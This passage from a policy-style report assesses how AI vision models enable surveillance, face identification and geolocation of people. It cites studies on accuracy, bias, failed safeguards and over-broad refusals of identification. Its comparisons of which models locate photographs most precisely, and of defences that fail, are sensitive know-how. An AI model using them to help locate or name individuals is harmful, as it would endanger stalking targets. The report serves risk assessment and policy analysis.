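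Another Flock tool lets police search for suspects by patterns of movement. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reported that WIRED had examined the prompts built into the tool and found fourteen that needed no number plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, such as visiting three or more shops in three days, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. The ACLU had complained in July 2025 that Flock was using its cameras "not just to investigate based on suspicion, but to generate suspicion". These searches work mainly on records of where vehicles have been, so they are stronger evidence of what plain-language access to a database can do than of what models that interpret video can do.

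Private companies can buy similar products. The security firm OpenEye offers businesses visual search and alerts that they set up in ordinary language, according to *OpenEye web services*.

It is less clear how far police use automated analysis on body-camera footage. Stanley warned in 2019 that police might add software that flags "suspicious" behaviour. As of November 2026, Mustafa and Husain had found published studies only of police tools that analyse the sound. But according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, departments already use specialised products to detect facial expressions, body movements and the use of force. These accounts could both be true if police have bought tools that no independent researcher has tested.

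The 2019 forecast about searching has largely come true in the United States, and automatic alerts are on sale. Continuous judgement of everyone in public has not arrived, partly because of cost and partly because people have objected. Fortune reports that dozens of cities and agencies have stopped working with Flock, amid concern that immigration authorities could access the data.

### China and the developers' own limits

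China is the usual example of what a state might do with fewer restraints. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, examines how new AI systems affect human rights there. A summary of the research in The Strategist, *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, says the Communist Party already uses large language models and other generative AI to deepen repression. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview with Fergus Ryan, adds that China exports these tools.

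This is good evidence that a powerful state wants language models for control, but weaker evidence about video, because censoring posts and monitoring opinion online are different tasks from interpreting camera footage. China also had a large surveillance system before these models existed, and could pay people to watch the footage that mattered most to it. The models may add most in places that were never important enough to justify a human viewer.

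AI developers can refuse to let their models be used for surveillance. According to nralston's personal blog, *Always Watching*, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company declined to loosen two restrictions on Claude, one of which rules out mass domestic surveillance of Americans. A government refused by one developer can still turn to another supplier or to open-weight models.

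Models used for surveillance don't have to be large. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with at most eight billion parameters, on graphics cards with up to 46 gigabytes of memory. A police force or a medium-sized company could easily afford such equipment.

### Accuracy on realistic footage

Benschop and colleagues, one of whom works at a Dutch police AI laboratory, had the models describe short videos, then used a separate program to match each description to the best-fitting label. On a collection of real fights and ordinary scenes, the models were 82% to 86% accurate without training for the task. They wrongly reported a fight in 8.5% to 24.5% of the ordinary videos.

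Those error rates are worse than they sound because fights are rare. The model with the fewest false alarms, VideoLLaMA-3, was 83% accurate, which implies that it caught about 75% of the fights. Suppose a camera network produces 10,000 clips, ten of which show a fight. The model would flag seven or eight of the fights and about 850 ordinary clips, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An officer sent to every alarm would soon stop responding, which could make the model useless as an alarm. But a viewer with time to spare could use it as a filter, watching about 860 clips instead of 10,000 and still finding about three-quarters of the fights.

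Other models make the opposite mistake and miss abnormal events. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, could identify abnormal events in clips from fixed cameras. With one prompt and three-second clips, it flagged only 4.5% of the abnormal clips, though it raised no false alarms. When the researchers added a list of events to look for, such as fighting, it flagged 53%, and 81% of its alarms were right. This was the best result on that set of clips. On a more complex set, no setting achieved an F1 score above 0.48.

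A model that misses almost everything when asked for "unusual" behaviour may still work fairly well for a user who knows what to ask for. Such a model is more useful to someone looking for people with a particular banner than to someone who wants it to decide who looks suspicious.

Police body-camera footage is harder to analyze than film from a fixed camera because it is dark, blurred and constantly moving. Princeton researchers assembled 185 hours of public body-camera recordings from Illinois, California, Texas and Washington, D.C., and asked 12 models what was happening, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a weapon. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

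Mustafa and Husain tested newer systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 27 British recordings totalling 118 minutes. The most accurate system overall combined several models with GPT-5 and had an F1 score of 63.1 out of 100 at detecting events. Of the events it reported, 13.6% had no basis in the recording, and it attributed 27.7% of the spoken remarks to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer. The recordings came mostly from news reports, so they over-represent serious incidents, and some may have been in the models' training data. All the systems processed a minute of footage in less than 39 seconds.

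Models also miss people who are far away, small in the picture or partly hidden. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) describes a system that tries to get round this by letting the model turn the camera towards something it can't see properly. If this works outside tests, getting better evidence will no longer depend on where the camera was already pointing.

### Unequal treatment

Average accuracy can hide differences in how a model treats people. *As an AI Language Model, “Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police”* (2024) asked language models whether to call the police about home surveillance videos. Their answers varied with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood and were also inconsistent in general. According to Penn State, a model could recommend calling the police when a video showed no crime, or flag one vehicle break-in and ignore a similar one. These models are at least two generations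 old, so the exact pattern may have changed.

Training data may be part of the cause. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) marked people in a large public collection of captioned images with more than 276 million labelled boxes. Men, and people whom the labelling software perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related content. The researchers also found that such pairings in the data predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two well-known image models. They did not measure how often surveillance software wrongly flags members of each group, which a city would need to know when choosing a product.

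Users can introduce bias even if the model has none. One possible alert that Stanley described in 2025 is a request to report any Black man who enters a neighbourhood. A model that carried out this instruction accurately would do more harm than one that often failed.

### Why an unreliable system can still do harm

Errors matter less in searching footage than in a laboratory project, where one bad step can ruin all the earlier work. If a model misses a protester on one camera, it may find the same person on the next. An authority that wants to intimidate a movement also doesn't need to find everyone, because identifying a quarter of the people at a march could be enough to keep many of them at home next time.

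A false alarm also mainly harms someone other than the software's user. A beginner who gets bad advice from an assistant loses a week of their own work, but when surveillance software flags the wrong person, that person has to deal with the police. One of the Princeton researchers said that even 95% accuracy would be too low to deploy such a system in the real world. Requiring higher accuracy is sensible for a department that wants the public's trust, but an institution that isn't accountable to the people it watches has no reason to do so.

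Human review helps only if the reviewer checks carefully. Mustafa and Husain note that people rely too much on automated aids, and a misattributed remark is easy to overlook in a fluent transcript. If the software attributes an officer's threat to the person under arrest, the written record reverses what happened.

Some harm doesn't depend on how accurate the analysis is. Stanley's 2019 report warned of chilling effects, in which people avoid lawful behaviour because they believe someone is scrutinising them. They can't see the system's error rate, so an inaccurate system might deter them nearly as much as an accurate one if they believe it works.

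Hiding faces protects people less than it appears to. Flock Safety advertises in *Flock FreeForm* that the product works without facial recognition, but a description of a tattoo, a jacket and a street corner can single out one person. Benschop and colleagues found that blurring faces lowered the models' accuracy at recognising fights by only two to five percentage points. It also raised the false-alarm rate by 2 to 10.5 points, so blurring meant to protect bystanders could cause the software to flag more of them.

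### "This software is older than the assistants"

Police and companies analysed video automatically long before chatbots could, so it is reasonable to argue that the new models change little. The 2019 ACLU report described software that labelled pedestrians by the type and colour of their clothes. It also cited researchers who had detected fights with nearly 90% accuracy, slightly better than the small models in 2025, although the tests used different videos.

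Some of the most alarming cases since then didn't need a vision-language model either. In May 2025, 404 Media revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched Flock's network for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The search covered more than 80,000 cameras, according to the outlet's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. Number-plate readers are enough for such a search once the police know which car to look for.

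The objection is strongest for tracking and identifying people the authorities already know, and weaker when the searcher has no name or number plate. Older software could find a blue suit because somebody had built a detector for suits, but it could not handle queries its makers had not foreseen. It also often disappointed its buyers. Stanley quotes an industry insider who said vendors had marketed it "way beyond real-life performance". The new products aren't reliably better. When the research firm IPVM tested one, some results were impressive and others were very bad.

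The greatest change may be for smaller organisations. Unlike national security agencies, shopping centres and small-town police departments could not commission special software, but they can now buy general-purpose search by subscription. This increases the number of possible abusers, even if it adds little to what the most powerful ones can do.

Automated analysis can also help the public monitor the police by reducing the work of reviewing footage. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes a study that searched New York police recordings for stops that officers had failed to document. With help from language models, reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops by viewing a quarter of the footage, at least twice as many as expected from a random quarter. The models used only the language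 in the recordings, so a transcript was enough for this task.

R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) argues that policies, not the technology, separate public security from state surveillance, and that AI review under human oversight can uncover evidence that people would overlook. This is persuasive where courts and elected officials can enforce the policies. Where they can't, the policies offer no protection, and the technology still makes abuse easier.

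### Legal limits

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Exceptions include searching for missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Most other biometric identification is legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk assessment.

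Those duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* confirms that these uses include biometric identification. Systems that categorise people by their bodies or try to recognise their emotions can also count as high-risk, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. The delay does not lift the ban on live identification, because the bans are in Chapter II of the Act and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule is in Chapter III.

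The Act's ban on biometric identification may not cover plain-language searches of video. A search for a person in an orange vest and a construction hat could lead the police to one individual without using a face or fingerprint. Other parts of the Act, and data protection law, could still apply.

In the United States, limits on this surveillance depend heavily on courts and local politics. Critics quoted by Fortune call Flock's camera network unconstitutional, warrantless mass surveillance, but judges have often disagreed. Futurism's *State of Surveillance* reports that courts in more than a dozen states have moved to let police check Flock's plate readers without a warrant. Dozens of cities have cancelled their contracts, but their residents still pass cameras in neighbouring towns.

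## Identifying and locating people from video by private users

A stalker or a thief has no camera network or police database, only a phone, perhaps camera glasses, and whatever other people post online. They are usually interested in one person or one house, and an obsessed stalker may spend weeks on the search. An assistant helps a police force mainly by saving labour, but that matters less to these users unless they have a great deal of footage. It helps them more if it tells them something they couldn't have worked out at all.

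Users need different information depending on what they already know. An abusive ex-partner knows the victim's name, face and friends, but may not know the new address. Someone who films a stranger on a train has footage of the person's face but doesn't know their name. A thief who has chosen a house wants to know when it will be empty. Locating a video, naming a person and inferring a routine are separate tasks, and the evidence about them is uneven.

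### Naming strangers through camera glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system that used a face captured by Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to find the person's name, home address, phone number and relatives. They tested it on people who did not know about it, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. WBUR (2025) reports that a young man approached Kashif Hoda at Harvard Square station, said he recognised him and mentioned Hoda's work. Hoda did not learn how the man had identified him until the students' video went viral a month later.

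The students said they had identified dozens of people, but some of those results are disputed, according to an article linked by the newsletter 1440. They also pretended to know some of their subjects, which may be the most worrying part of the demonstration because people tend to trust someone who knows their name and job. The demonstration shows that such a system can work, but without a count of failed attempts, we can't tell how often it does.

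I-XRAY relied more on face search than on the camera. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab describes it as a combination of Meta smart glasses with face-search engines, language models and public databases. According to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, it did not work on the 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox because he had opted out of PimEyes, a website that searches for other pictures of a face. A face search needs only one clear picture, so an ordinary photograph would also have worked, but the glasses made the process quicker and less noticeable.

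Nguyen and Ardayfio kept their code private and published advice on getting out of the databases. PimEyes banned their accounts, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*. Neither the advice nor the bans protect people much, because opting out helps only those who know to do it, and a stalker is unlikely to publish a video that would alert PimEyes.

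### Meta's NameTag

Identifying strangers by face requires a large collection of named faces. Meta had one covering a billion people from Facebook until lawsuits led the company to delete it, according to Pero (2026) in *Meta Thinks It Can Convince You That Smart Glasses Need Facial Recognition*.

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was developing a face recognition feature for its glasses, called NameTag. According to MacRumors (2026), the glasses might recognise only people the wearer knows through a Meta service, or also strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. They reportedly wouldn't let the wearer look up just anyone. In April, 75 organisations signed a letter asking Meta to abandon the idea.

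Two months later, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that core parts of the system were already in the Meta AI app, which had more than 50 million downloads. Meta had not switched them on. The code would have compared faces with a set stored on the user's own device. WIRED also found that it would have cropped and stored the faces it failed to recognise, presumably including those of passers-by who had not consented. Meta's head of communications replied that the feature "does not exist". *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company removed the code one day after WIRED's report.

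In July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a version of NameTag that would recognise only people whom the wearer had met and chosen to remember, with no central database. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent, published in August, for a different use, in which face recognition picks out people in footage to make a highlight reel of an evening. The patent does not mean that Meta will release such a product, and as of September the company had not announced NameTag for consumers, according to virtual.reality.news.

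Bosworth's version would be of little help to someone who has only a stranger's face, or to an abusive partner, who can already recognise the victim without glasses. A version that covered public Instagram accounts would be far more dangerous, because it could name many strangers on sight without a face-search website. For this task, the size of the face collection matters more than how well a model understands video.

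### How closely models can place a picture

General-purpose assistants can locate a picture on their own, without a collection of faces. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs in California that imitate what people post online, including selfies and pictures of homes. They asked 13 models where each one was taken, and gave the same task to 268 people with little or no experience of it. The last column of the table uses 564 metres because California law treats a location within that radius as precise.

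| Who answered | Gave a usable address | Median error of those answers | Within 564 metres, out of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30 km | 5.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 89% | 31 km | 7.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro placed more than three times as many photographs within 564 metres of their true location as human participants did. But the participants were a weak baseline. Luo and colleagues recruited them on a website for small paid tasks, so they had much less reason than a stalker to spend an evening on one picture.

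Even a good location estimate rarely identifies an address. A circle with a radius of 564 metres covers one square kilometre, which might hold a thousand homes in a Californian suburb. A circle with a radius equal to GPT-5's median error covers about 60 square kilometres, compared with more than 4,300 for the people's median error. That greatly reduces the area to search, but it is most useful to someone with other information, such as an ex-partner who already suspects which town the victim moved to.

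The models also did worse on pictures of homes, which matter most. The share they located to within 564 metres was 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of people elsewhere, and almost three points lower still when a picture showed both a home and a person.

In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) likewise found that results depend on the kind of picture. The 25 models they tested did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

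Progress over time is harder to judge because tests use different sets of pictures. In early 2025, many models had median errors below 300 km on single Google Street View images in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). A year later, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 7.3 km on single street views in *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The streets in *ERGeoBench* were within 5 km of the centres of large cities, so a model that recognised the city and pointed at its centre would be at most about 5 km out. The share of answers within one kilometre is a better measure of precision on that test.

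### What video adds to one photograph

ERGeoBench also shows how much a wider view helps, although it used panoramas rather than continuous video. Gemini 3 Flash located 15.0% of the scenes to within a kilometre from one fixed view, 20.9% from the whole panorama, and 23.0% when it could turn and zoom as it chose. A video that pans around a street might bring a similar gain of several percentage points, but some of the benefit came from zooming, which also works on a sharp photograph. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 7.4% to 8.7% when it could look around.

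Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *VidTAG*, tested a model built only for locating video on real street-level footage. It placed 41.0% of frames within a kilometre of their true location, compared with 22.5% for an image model that handled each frame separately. Better analysis of individual frames accounted for almost 14 of the 18.5 percentage points gained, and the parts of the system that connect frames added less than five. Connecting the frames mainly produced a smooth route instead of one that jumped around the map. VidTAG was also trained on recordings from the same collection as the test videos, so someone with an ordinary assistant and a clip of a living room shouldn't expect anything like 41%.

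Researchers have barely studied what a video's sound adds to its images. *The Sonar Moment* (2026) calls location from audio "unexplored" and notes that existing tests often cover narrow subjects such as birdsong. Written context may help more than sound. In tests on Korean street views, *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) found that the type of input, including whether a revealing caption came with the picture, affected precision more than the model's size or design. A text-only assistant can also use a caption, so part of the risk from a video post exists even without video understanding.

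A video assistant's clearest advantage is with long footage. Someone who streams every day soon leaves hundreds of hours online. At the price Stanley estimated for surveillance footage, a model could process 100 hours for $10, while a person would need two and a half working weeks to watch them. An obsessed fan may watch it all anyway, but a casual harasser probably wouldn't.

### Routines and empty homes

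Luo and colleagues warn that everyday photographs can expose the places a person regularly visits. However, they tested only single pictures, not whether a model could reconstruct someone's week. VidTAG can trace a route within one recording, but identifying a routine requires many recordings with known dates. Neither study tested whether a model can detect that a home is empty.

Luo and colleagues cite a 2019 case, from before these assistants existed, in which a stalker worked out where the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka lived from a small detail in a picture of her. The case shows that pictures can lead a stalker to someone's home, and that a determined person could do this without AI. When the researchers recreated that type of picture, it was the hardest in their collection to locate, and the models placed only 3.5% of such pictures within 564 metres. The assistants of 2025 would probably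 have helped that stalker less than the stalker's own patient effort did.

Burglary fits the threat model less well. A burglar needs to know whether a particular house is empty at a particular time, and old footage is poor evidence of that. If the owner has announced a holiday online, the burglar can understand the post without AI. Live footage could be more useful, but a burglar who can point a camera at the house can also watch it in person.

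### Face search, volunteers and tracking tags

Private users already have other ways to do each of these things, and they differ in where they beat an assistant.

| What the user wants | Existing alternative | Its advantage | What an assistant could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's name | Face-search websites | A huge collection of faces | A profile compiled from the results |
| The location of a video | Volunteers who place pictures as a hobby or for investigations | Skill, and other people to check the answer | An answer within seconds |
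| A known person's movements | Tracking tags | A continuous and fairly exact position | No need to get near the victim |

Of these, a tracking tag is the hardest for the assistant to improve on. An abusive partner often has access to the victim's belongings and can hide a tag in them, so guesses that miss by several kilometres add almost nothing. But many phones now warn their owners when an unknown tag is travelling with them, while nobody can detect that someone is analysing their posts. The assistant is therefore a more realistic tool for a stalker at a distance than for one in the same house.

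Volunteers are probably better than most assistants at difficult pictures, but someone who asks them for help finding a particular woman's home may have to explain why. Using an assistant removes that check unless its developer builds in another one.

### Rules about names, answers about places

*MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants, describes GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini as trained to avoid identifying people in images by default. Because of this training, a model may answer "unknown" even after the user has supplied a labelled picture of the person, although poor lighting or an unusual angle can also cause that answer.

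Refusal counts alone are a poor measure of protection. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tests whether models can re-identify people, counts any attempt as an answer, even a wrong one. A model that never refuses but usually gives the wrong name would score badly on refusals. It would be little help to a stalker, although it could still send them to the wrong person.

Assistants were much more likely to name a place. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an address for roughly four photographs in five, Claude Opus 4 for one in four and GPT-4o for one in eight. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have failed to give an address in the required form rather than refused. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

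GPT-4o's low answer rate offers limited reassurance, because the model located as many photographs to within 564 metres as the human participants, who almost always answered. Nearly half of the addresses it gave were that accurate. It seems to have answered mainly when the photograph was easy to locate, which is when an answer can do the most harm.

Luo and colleagues also tried five defences, and none gave reliable protection without making the models less useful. A separate safety filter consistently classed the pictures as safe. Blurring revealing details left others the models could use. Instructions to the model blocked harmless questions and let some risky ones through.

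### The cost of refusing everyone

A complete ban on recognising people would harm blind users most, because they can't see which of their friends has arrived. Bosworth gave this as one reason for NameTag, but added that he would use it himself to remember people's names and what they had last talked about, so accessibility isn't Meta's only motive. Blind users' need is still real, and a tool that recognised only people who had agreed to it would meet much of that need and be useless for naming strangers. The default that *MMPB* describes can prevent even recognition of people who have agreed.

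Good and bad uses of geolocation are harder to separate. Grainge and colleagues list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching among the benefits. Investigative journalists also need to check whether a video of an attack was filmed where people claim. A journalist and a stalker can upload the same clip with the same question, and both may want the exact street.

A developer could compromise by answering precisely about public places and naming only the region for pictures of homes. This would block many of the most dangerous requests, but the answers would also be too vague for a journalist investigating an air strike on a house. It also wouldn't restrict people who use open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick, one such model, gave an address for 89% of the photographs in Luo and colleagues' test, though its danger was limited because it was barely more accurate than the untrained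 people.
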